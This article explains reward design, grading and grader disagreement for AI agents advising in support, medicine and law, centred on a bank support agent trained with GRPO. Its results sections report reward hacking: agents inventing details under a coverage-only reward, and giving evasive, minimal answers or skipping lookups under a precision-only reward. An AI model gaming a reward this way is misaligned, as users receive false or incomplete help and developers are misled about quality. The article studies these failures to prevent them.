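# Reward design and supervision for AI agents that advise in medicine and law

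## How a customer support agent is trained by reward

Reward design is the choice of what to score, and how, when a machine learns from scores. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Later it writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervision covers the expert answers used for comparison, the criteria experts write, the model that applies those criteria to score answers, and the people who monitor the system once customers or patients use it.

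Training by reward works best where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic or software. Few answers in medicine and law can be checked this way. More than one answer may be acceptable, experts disagree about which is best, and much of the reasoning behind a good answer is never written down. When AI agents (models that can also act, for instance by searching records, before they reply) are trained to advise in these fields, the scores they learn from are therefore open to doubt.

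Customer support is a useful case to look at first because it is easier than medicine or law. Most of what a support agent tells a customer can be checked against company records. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the company T-Tech trained to answer questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for bringing in friends. The paper gives the full reward and the versions that were discarded, and it reports a test of the agent with live customers.

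### Policies, rewards and judges

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. A reward is the number an action receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A thermostat that starts by switching at random will, after enough trials, learn to heat the room when it is cold. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is usually the whole answer, and the policy is the model itself.

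When a program computes the reward, researchers call it a verifiable reward. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which replaced a learned model of human preferences with a checking function. Lambert, who worked on that project, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the final number from the answer and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. But if the task is to explain opportunity cost, many different answers are good, and no program can pick them out.

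A person or a model has to read such answers to grade them. Often the grader is a second language model, called a judge. The judge may also see a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, for comparison. At T-Tech, the reference answers were the replies that human operators had sent to the same customers.

T-Tech's reward is something between a program's check and a judge's opinion. No program can mark a paragraph about a late bonus as right or wrong, but the paragraph can be split into single factual claims, and a judge can check each one against a document or a customer record.

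### One training step

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the procedure that uses rewards to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which needs a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO needs fewer computing resources because it replaces that prediction with an average. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.

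Suppose the agent drafts four replies to a customer who asks where her bonus is, and the replies earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.3. Each reply then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply that earned 1.0 and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others, most strongly in the reply that earned 0.2. A cap on how far one update can shift the probabilities keeps a single lucky reply from changing the model too much. Credit goes to the reply as a whole, so if the highest-scoring reply contains a false sentence, that sentence becomes more probable too.

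Only differences in reward within the group affect training. If all four replies get a reward of 0.4, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A reward is therefore useful to the extent that it separates better replies from worse ones among those the same model would plausibly write.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.90, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.98 exactly the same four advantages as the rewards for the bonus replies, even though their spread is a tenth as large. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this as a bias that gives too much weight to prompts on which nearly every answer succeeds or nearly every answer fails. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping the division, since a prompt with one success among many failures may be exactly the kind worth learning from. T-Tech dropped it, so the four replies about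 the bonus get advantages of −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5, and the closely bunched group moves the model a tenth as much. This seems the safer choice when a judge assigns the scores, because a gap of 0.02 may be only grading noise.

Stoianov and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 4,270 past conversations for only 40 steps, with 256 prompts per step and eight attempts at each prompt. They left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues had defended that omission for mathematics, where a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the model drifts. A judge may not, so T-Tech had to rely on tests after training to catch any damage.

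### Why the operators' replies were unreliable references

At each turn the agent reads the conversation and can call any of seven read-only tools, which look up the customer's applications and offers or search the company's help documents. It can then answer, ask a question, hand the conversation to a human operator, or send the customer back to general support.

The obvious way to train a customer support agent, having it copy human operators, is flawed because operators see information the agent cannot. For example, an operator who writes that a bonus will arrive on Friday may have read the date in a restricted record. A model trained to copy that sentence learns to name a day without looking it up.

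To find out how common this was, Stoianov and colleagues built a checking agent called Walker on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Walker split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and searched the help documents and customer data for support. It fully verified 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claim or question. About half of the roughly 2,190 claims without full support concerned missing or incomplete customer records. The rest involved either general rules that nobody had documented or procedural points, such as whether support could reconsider a decision.

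Few of these claims seem to have been false. A manual review found operator errors in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. Walker also flagged too much. On 100 test examples, it caught 90% of the real gaps, but a third of its flags were false alarms. If those rates hold for the full set, the share of claims without support was closer to a fifth than a quarter. Even a correct reply could be a bad one to imitate if its claims lacked support.

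T-Tech used the unverified claims to find gaps in its help documents and in the agent's tools. For example, one operator had told a customer that the status of a completed referral updates within 96 hours. Walker found no source for this, and an editor added the rule to the help documents. Over several rounds, the documents grew from about 34,000 to 47,000 tokens. Developers also learned from the reports which customer data the agent's tools still couldn't reach.

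T-Tech first tried the simpler method of having a model rewrite each operator reply without its unsupported claims, then training the agent to imitate the result. That agent addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test cases, against 80.4% for an agent with the same tools that imitated GPT-5.5, a stronger OpenAI model. Cutting the unsupported claims had probably left many replies true but incomplete. Under GRPO, the agent instead earns credit for covering the verified claims in the operator's reply, in any wording, and the unverified claims do not count.

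### The reward formula

The final reward for a text reply is

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + r) × w × t

and its terms are as follows.

- p is factual precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the claims in the reply are backed by evidence that the agent itself retrieved in that conversation. The operator's reply plays no part in it. A reply with no factual claims at all cannot score above 0.6.
- c is coverage, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the operator's verified content the reply expresses. Coverage cannot exceed the degree to which the reply addresses what the customer wanted. If the operator's reply holds no verified claims, that degree alone sets c, and an honest refusal of an unanswerable request gets at least 0.5.
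- r is a bonus for looking things up, equal to 0.2 × p × q, where q is the fraction of the relevant help sections that the agent opened. If the case needs no lookup, q is zero.
- w is a penalty factor for broken rules, equal to 0.4 + 0.6(1 − v). The severity v, from 0 to 1, adds up the weights of any of ten yes-or-no checks that the reply fails, a small rubric, and normally includes a little for missing the customer's intent.
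- t is a penalty factor for the agent's conduct on the way to the reply. It is 1 for a normal run. An overlong model call, a long stretch of blank output or a missing final tool call each halves it, and past a total of 5,000 generated tokens it shrinks with the square of the length.

GPT-5.5 acted as judge. It assessed precision and coverage by comparing all the attempts at one conversation side by side. This method comes from OpenPipe's *RULER*, in which a language model ranks several attempts against one another without labelled data. It suits GRPO, which does not need absolute scores.

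The core of the formula, p(0.3 + 0.7c), determines how the agent should trade truth against completeness. T-Tech's earlier versions used F1, the harmonic mean 2pc/(p + c), which is a standard way to combine two such scores. Three imaginary replies show the difference.

| Reply | p | c | p(0.3 + 0.7c) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly supported, half complete | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Fully supported, covers none of the operator's points | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
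| Half supported, complete | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

F1 ranks the complete but half-supported reply highest. The new core ranks it just below the mostly supported one, and gives some credit to a reply that is accurate but misses the operator's points. It also still rewards accuracy strongly when coverage is poor. At a coverage of 0.2, raising precision from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.05 to F1 and 0.22 to the new core.

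The other terms adjust this core score. The mostly supported reply has a core score of 0.52. If the agent opened every relevant help section, a lookup bonus of 0.16 raises the total to 0.68. If the reply also tells an invited friend how large the inviter's bonus is, which the rules forbid, it fails a check with a weight of 0.5. This lowers the factor w to 0.7 and the reward to about 0.48, even if everything the reply says about the bonus is true.

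Outcomes without text had their own strict rules. Handing over to a human earned a reward only if the customer's last message seemed to ask for a human, or if the case called for no help document and none of the eight attempts had looked up customer data. Even then, the reward was smaller if another attempt had produced a better text reply.

### What each version of the reward produced

Stoianov and colleagues compared the rewards on 500 past conversations that the company's existing bot had failed to close. The judge flagged a text answer as a hallucination if it contained an unsupported statement, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. Intent match is the share of all outcomes that addressed the customer's need. The last column matters because an agent can avoid hallucinations by rarely answering.

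| Training | Hallucinations, % of text answers | Intent match, % | Text answers, % of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.6-27B as released) | 68.6 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5, filtered | 13.6 | 80.4 | 60.2 |
| Reward: coverage only, verified claims | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Reward: precision only | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Reward: F1, all operator claims | 39.1 | 72.6 | 81.2 |
| Reward: F1, verified claims | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
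| F1 with lookup bonus | 26.7 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| F1 with lookup bonus and rule penalty | 17.2 | 59.1 | 79.8 |
| New core with lookup bonus and rule penalty | 12.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| Same, with the ten checks and an intent penalty | 8.1 | 70.5 | 89.3 |
| Final reward, with conduct penalties | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

Rewarding coverage alone made the agent worse than no training at all. It learned to mention whatever an operator might have mentioned, and the reward did not discourage it from inventing the details. Rewarding precision alone led the agent to give short replies, leave parts of a question unanswered or defer to an operator, because saying less reduced the risk of saying something false.

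This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving, or while worsening, what the designers wanted it to measure. An agent can do this without any intent to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists neglecting whatever isn't measured as one form of reward hacking, along with tampering with tests and exploiting a learned reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the way a reward reduces a complex aim to a single number, with intensive training exposing what that number leaves out. T-Tech saw another case with the early F1 reward, when the agent almost stopped opening the help documents and answered from memorized patterns. T-Tech added the lookup bonus to correct this. Doubling that bonus raised hallucinations from 26.7% back up to 30.7%, possibly because replies could then reach the reward cap of 1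 without being especially accurate.

Other groups have seen the same evasions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a model that minimized its errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, and adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail further. But the answers' win rate in comparisons fell to 36.9%, because the model padded them with true statements barely related to the question. These gains may also be fragile. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-ran a GRPO reward for factuality on a reduced budget and found that precision rose by 1.1 points on one test set and 2.8 on another, roughly a tenth of the published effect, while the answers became less detailed. T-Tech's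 own comparisons come from one company, one language and one base model.

T-Tech's gains came with a fall in intent match, from 89.0% before training to 71.5% after it. Part of this fall is acceptable, because the intent judge does not check facts and an answer with an invented payment date can still match the customer's question. But GPT-5.5 reached 86.0% with a hallucination rate of 17.5%, so good grounding hardly requires a drop this large. The comparison with imitation also needs some care, because the final agent's hallucination rate of 8.6% applies to a much larger number of text answers. Counted over all outcomes, flagged answers come to about 7.6% for the final agent and 8.2% for the imitator. Compared with imitation, GRPO mainly increased the number of answers, by nearly half, while the total number of bad ones stayed similar.

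GPT-5.5 supplied both the training scores and these test results, which would be a concern on its own, but Stoianov and colleagues also had models from two other families regrade the answers. One flagged 4.5% of the imitator's answers and 1.5% of the final agent's; the other flagged 5.2% and 1.7%. The ranking stayed the same under both new graders, but the absolute rates depend heavily on which model grades.

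### The tests on live customers

T-Tech next tested the candidates with real customers for nine days, randomly assigning 19,118 of them to one of four new agents or to the existing bot, which followed a hand-built dialogue tree. Human assessors, who did not know which system they were reading, then looked for critical errors in 800 conversations from each of the three agents that T-Tech had trained itself.

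| System | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bot | 63.3% | baseline | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, style variant | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The style variant looked more helpful in offline tests but did poorly in live use. Its reward replaced coverage with a blend of two scores, one for how closely a reply followed a template of good operator practice for that type of case (in structure, level of detail and tone) and one for how well it met the customer's intent. Offline, a judge preferred its replies to those of the final agent in 74.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Stoianov and colleagues had calibrated that judge against human annotators on 1,500 pairs of answers, with reasonable agreement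 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The variant also scored slightly higher on intent match. In live use, however, it closed the fewest conversations of the four new agents and saved the operators much less time.

A judge's preferences can evidently match people's and still be a poor guide to which answer resolves the customer's problem. The trial does not show exactly why. The style variant also hallucinated far more often offline, in 23.5% of its text answers, and its reward differed from the final one in several ways, so something other than its style may have sent customers to an operator. Intent match was no better a guide, since the final agent scored nine points below the imitator on it offline but closed more conversations online.

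A larger randomized test then compared the final agent with the existing bot over eight days, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. The new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the existing bot, a difference of 17.5 points (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 18.8). Operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. Some conversations may have closed because the customer gave up, not because the problem was solved. Repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which is somewhat reassuring. Satisfaction scores were slightly lower with the new agent, but not significantly so.

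Assessors found a critical error in 0.7% of 722 reviewed segments (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), well below T-Tech's limit of 5%. Lesser errors were much more common. At least one consultation error occurred in 9.3% of the reviewed interactions with the agent, compared with 25.9% for the old bot. In the first weeks after launch, the agent's rate was about 12%.

The larger test compared the old system with an entirely new one, including the repaired documents and the new tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. In the nine-day trial, the agent that only imitated GPT-5.5 already closed 82.2% of conversations, so most of the gain in automation probably comes from having a capable model with good tools. The benefit of the reward is clearer in the error rates. Assessors found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the imitating agent's answers and 0.6% of the final agent's,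 and the final agent also made fewer critical errors.

### What made supervision feasible

T-Tech's method leans on conditions that its algorithm did not create, and medicine and law share few of them.

The knowledge the support agent needed fitted into twelve files, and when a rule was missing, an editor could ask the responsible team and write down the answer. No editor can complete the medical literature or the case law that way, and no team has the authority to settle conflicts between those sources. The support agent's claims were also easier to check, because records show whether a bonus has been paid. Deciding whether a headache warrants a scan, or whether a clause will hold up in court, requires judgment on incomplete facts. A precision score can test the facts that go into such a judgment, but it tests the judgment itself much less well.

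T-Tech had results within days, which is how it learned that the style variant, favoured by every offline measure of style, was a mistake. A missed diagnosis may take months to surface, and a badly drafted contract may look fine until the parties have a dispute, so a medical or legal agent with a similar flaw could stay in service for a long time. T-Tech could also try five systems on real customers and accept a limit of 5% critical errors, which few hospitals would do, because its errors did little harm. A wrong statement about a referral bonus loses someone a small sum or makes them send a second message.

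Finally, the agent could hand a customer over to a human operator in the same chat. The operators had fuller access to the records, and in the larger test they still took about one conversation in five. A customer whom the agent could not help lost only a few minutes, so the reward could reasonably rank a hand-over below an answer. For a medical or legal agent, referral often means sending someone elsewhere, which takes time and money, and whoever designs the reward has to decide when a referral is worth it.

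## Why medical and legal answers are harder to grade

Medical and legal advice is hard to grade for five reasons: several answers may be acceptable; experts leave much of their reasoning unwritten; questions often lack facts that the answer depends on; the right answer can change with the jurisdiction, the guideline or the patient; and the outcome that might show whether the advice was right comes late or never.

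### The five difficulties in practice

A diagnosis often has one correct answer, but the choice of treatment often has several. Parsons illustrates this in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing* with two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, who have the same slow-growing prostate tumour. Both can have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of incontinence and sexual problems, or have regular tests and treat the tumour only if it grows. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the tumour does, so his doctor recommends monitoring. A program could check both men's diagnoses against one label, but a single reference answer for treatment would be wrong for one of them.

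Specialists can also disagree about a diagnosis. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75.3% overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline finding. When a question has no single right answer, a test can at least record that. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a set of simulated consultations, sorts the possible treatments in each case into required, acceptable, optional and contraindicated.

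Some expert reasoning is hard to record because it is tacit. Parsons describes how experienced doctors match a patient to a remembered pattern of disease almost without thinking, which leaves them little to write down. In a legal example, *Tergek v Türkiye*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner was proportionate, because people outside can hide messages in a large stack of copies and prison staff can't reasonably check every page. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave the facts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found that its analysis missed this point. They attributed the gap to tacit knowledge of what a workable prison routine requires. The judgment mentions the problem, so a grader who has read it knows what to look for. If no court had decided the question, the grader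 would have to think of the problem unprompted.

*Tergek* also shows how missing facts affect grading. GPT-5.4 leaned towards finding the restriction unlawful, while the Court accepted its legal basis because the parties did not dispute it. GPT-5.4 had not received the parties' submissions, so a grader who only compares its answer with the judgment penalizes it for missing a fact it was not given. Medical test questions have similar gaps. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes questions that ask for a clinical score from notes covering weeks or months, without specifying whether the score should reflect the patient's state on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge.

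Even a complete question can have different answers in different places or years. Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them into an equivalent dose of morphine, and the conversion for methadone depends on which edition of the US guidance they follow. Two doctors can therefore give different figures for the same prescription and both be right under the edition they used. In *Tergek*, the Turkish Constitutional Court overturned a lower court's finding that a restriction was unlawful, so an answer that relied on the lower court would have been out of date after that.

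Waiting for the outcome seldom helps to grade an answer. According to Parsons, fewer than 3 in 100 men with early prostate cancer died of it within 15 years, whether they chose treatment or monitoring, although the cancer spread about twice as often under monitoring. That is too long to wait during training, and even when a patient does well, nobody learns how he would have done with the other choice. In law, a flaw in a contract may never be discovered.

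Even when a legal outcome is available, it may be a poor grade. The Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases that Raina and colleagues used, so a program that always answers "violation" would be right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 did as well as that with two of the three prompts tested, and got one more case right with the third. The correctness of its predictions was almost unrelated to how thorough human graders found its reasoning (a correlation of 0.08).

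### How far doctors agree

Doctors agree well when they judge specific actions that are clearly right or wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic, for real written consultations between generalists and specialists, with missing context left in. Among the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate, the experts' ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. That figure excludes actions in the uncertain middle of the scale, where many treatment choices fall.

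In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Twenty-five physicians each chose one option per case. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.244), and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option received more than 70% of the votes. The researchers designed the cases to force a conflict of values, so the result describes hard choices rather than everyday practice.

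Grading whole answers falls somewhere between these two. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, had fifteen clinicians rate 200 AI outputs and 50 physicians' replies from Reddit. The rubric covers ten domains, including accuracy, safety and empathy, each rated on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Depending on the task, two clinicians gave the same rating only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. When the team merged the scale into agree and disagree, the range rose to 59.3% to 79.6%, partly because having fewer options makes chance matches more likely. But a chance-corrected measure that gives partial credit for near misses (Gwet's AC2) ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, so many of the disagreements were probably a matter of degree.

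The clinicians also had to imagine an expert's answer before they scored, so each was in effect grading against a private reference answer. Eight of the fifteen felt only "somewhat confident" in imagining that answer.

### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, physicians mark whether a model's reply meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement among these physicians. The data contain 60,896 yes-or-no marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

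Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition, which divides the variation in the marks among possible sources. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4%, which means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet. The remaining 81.8% was at the level of the individual case. This is a share of all variation in the marks, not just disagreement, so it includes variation that arises because some replies meet a criterion and others don't. When they analysed disagreement alone, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% and the case-level remainder was 93% to 96%.

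Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the length of the reply explained little of that remainder. Discarding the marks of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The clearest clue to the cause came from a subset of 8,526 cases for which physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the prompt.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
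|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

In HealthBench, missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. This is compatible with the sharp disagreement among doctors on the dilemmas of Chandak and colleagues, because those doctors had to choose a treatment, while HealthBench's physicians judged whether someone else's reply met a criterion. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply sets out the patient's options fairly.

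People who write training prompts can supply the facts that graders would otherwise have to guess, such as the patient's age, other illnesses, current drugs and the guideline in force, or the jurisdiction and date for a legal question. If this lowered disagreement on incomplete prompts to the 13.2% seen on complete ones, disagreement across the subset would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, or by nearly a third. That estimate is optimistic because context wasn't removed at random, so the incomplete prompts may differ in other ways, and because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

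Filling every gap would also leave a policy with no practice at noticing when something is missing, and real patients leave things out. A sensible compromise is to leave some prompts incomplete on purpose and write a criterion that names the missing fact, such as "asks whether the patient is pregnant". The criterion probably has to be that specific, since HealthBench's criteria on seeking context had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30.0%.

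### 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.14

Studies of agreement among lawyers are smaller. Raina and colleagues had three senior law students, supervised by an expert, grade GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 freedom-of-expression cases. The Court's test has four steps: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed it, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The students marked whether each step was present, 240 steps in all. They agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14.

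Both numbers are correct. Three graders form three pairs, so 240 steps give 720 pairs. The students split two to one on 11 steps, and each split produces two disagreeing pairs, which leaves 698 of the 720 pairs, or 96.9%, in agreement. But nearly every mark was a yes. The published averages work out at 13 noes among 720 marks, and graders who said yes at random that often would agree on about 96.5% of pairs. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the graders filled:

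kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.9694 − 0.9645) / (1 − 0.9645) ≈ 0.14

Raina and colleagues call the low value an artefact of the lopsided marks, and I agree that it doesn't mean the students saw the analyses very differently. The 97% also establishes little. The 13 noes were spread over 11 split steps, so apparently all three students never marked the same step as missing, and the data can't show whether they would recognize the same omission. A criterion that almost every answer passes would also be nearly useless as a reward, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer passes.

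The students also scored each step's thoroughness from 1 to 5. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was again near zero (0.09). All three students ranked the three prompts in the same order, so their broad comparisons were more reliable than their exact scores.

### Splitting answers into smaller units

Lawyers already split answers into parts when they review them. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they check a colleague's work. One compared each sentence with the matching part of the contract, while another would list, for example, five exceptions and look for all five. The team then built a tool that divides an answer into self-contained points. A reviewer tags each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adds any that are missing. Two legal experts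 graded 150 answers about contracts both with the tool and on an ordinary five-point scale.

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in medicine. Six physicians graded 300 answers to real patients' questions, some as a whole and some sentence by sentence, with three physicians grading each answer. The sentence column shows two values, one for each way of combining the marks.

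| What the experts judged | Agreement, whole answer | Agreement, small units |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts: correctness | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Contracts: relevance | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Patients' questions: correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Patients' questions: relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 / 0.29 |
| Patients' questions: disclosure of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.27 |

Readers can compare values within a row but not between the two studies, because Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread marks evenly across the labels. On the law students' marks, Randolph's kappa would be 0.94 instead of 0.14.

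In both fields, splitting answers into smaller parts helped with grading correctness, since a grader can check one statement against a contract or against medical knowledge. The gain in law is less certain, because the tool also changed the grading scale and only two people took part. Splitting did not help with grading relevance, and made it much worse in medicine, because whether a sentence matters depends on the rest of the answer and on what the asker needs. In an example from Enguehard and colleagues, the question is about payment terms, and the point that an order form may set different terms is tagged "irrelevant", though many lawyers would call it an important caveat.

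Disclosure of risks stayed low either way, probably because graders have to imagine what the answer should have included.

Grading answers as a whole can also distort correctness scores. Bologna and colleagues found that physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graded whole but 0.99 when graded sentence by sentence. These answers were shorter than the models', and the graders may have treated brevity as an error. Grading every sentence took nearly twice as long as grading whole answers, but grading a sample of three sentences per answer gave similar results in about the same time as whole-answer grading.

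### How disagreement becomes noise in a GRPO group

If every answer has a correct mark and each physician independently misses it with probability e, two physicians disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). HealthBench's disagreement rate of 22.5% corresponds to an e of about 0.13.

A grader might score four answers to one prompt, where A and B deserve a 1 and C and D deserve a 0. Its only mistake is giving B a 0.

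| Answer | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with one slip | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The slip makes a good answer less probable and also changes the advantages of the other three. At this error rate, about 42% of groups of four contain at least one wrong mark. If all four answers deserve a 1, the correct advantages are all zero and the group should produce no update, but a single slip gives the wrongly marked answer an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. This may happen often, because GRPO compares drafts by the same model and many of them will be about equally good.

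Random grading errors partly cancel over many prompts. With an error rate e of 13%, the average reward gap between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, or about 0.74. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives the general rule for GRPO without division by the standard deviation: the learning signal is multiplied by one minus the false-pass rate minus the false-fail rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that as long as this factor is above zero, training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. A majority vote of three independent physicians cuts the error rate from 13% to under 5% and raises the gap to about 0.91.

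*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared random and consistent reward errors in a small model trained on school mathematics. Flipping 10% of the rewards at random had no measurable effect. Two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from exact rewards, while a reward that checked only the format of the answer kept 30% and 16%. Random errors can cancel out in mathematics because there is a true answer, so the result may carry over poorly to advice. Even for mathematics-style tasks, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that real checkers are usually deterministic and so repeat their mistakes. It also argues that some earlier findings of robustness relied on "noisy" data that still contained many correct labels.

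### Bias towards one school of practice

A judge may prefer surgery or radiation to monitoring even when both are acceptable. If two of four answers recommend each option, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are the same values the answers would get if the first two were better, so the preference can't be detected from them. Over enough such prompts, the policy comes to recommend treatment to men like Tomás too. More training data makes this worse, and adding graders who share the preference doesn't help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

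Even a fair sample of physicians can have a similar effect. Suppose 55% prefer one option and 45% the other, and a randomly chosen physician grades each answer by whether it matches their own choice. A policy that always recommends the majority option earns 0.55 on average, while one that recommends each option as often as physicians do earns 0.505 (0.55² + 0.45²). Training on this reward therefore favours giving every patient the majority's answer.

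Existing models already behave much like this. Chandak and colleagues gave twelve models each medical dilemma ten times. In the typical case, eleven of the models made the same recommendation every time, and they were just as consistent when physicians were divided. Most models' choices reflected values within the range of the physician panel, so their opinions are defensible, but a single model would apply its own values to every patient. Models used as judges can also share a bias. In the study by Raina and colleagues, three judge models from different companies agreed with one another on thoroughness far more than the law students did (0.41 against 0.09), yet their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

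Researchers don't know how much of physicians' disagreement is random and how much reflects stable differences in judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two because no physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice. General strictness is a small problem, and GRPO removes much of it if one physician grades the whole group, since subtracting the group's mean cancels whatever all the marks have in common. The subtraction does not remove a preference for one treatment. To find such a preference, developers need graders trained in different places and traditions, and must compare which answers each set of graders prefers, because an agreement rate alone won't reveal it.

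## Grading against reference answers

Even T-Tech's short training run produced about 82,000 answers that needed a score, more than any panel of doctors or lawyers could grade. Instead, an expert can write one reference answer per question in advance, and a program or a model can compare every attempt with it. This kind of reward measures how close an answer is to the reference, so it measures quality only if all good answers resemble the reference.

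### Exact match, a verdict or a degree of confidence

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program standardizes the format of the final answer and awards 1 only if it is identical to the reference. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Medical and legal wording probably causes similar problems, since a program will reject "heart attack" if the reference answer is "myocardial infarction".

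A judge can recognize that the two phrases mean the same thing. It reads the question, the reference and the policy's answer, then replies yes or no, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Developers can also ignore the reply and use the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two words:

soft reward = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the judge model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the soft reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This is the judge's confidence that the answer matches the reference, not partial credit. A half-right answer may get 0.02 if the judge is confident that it doesn't match.

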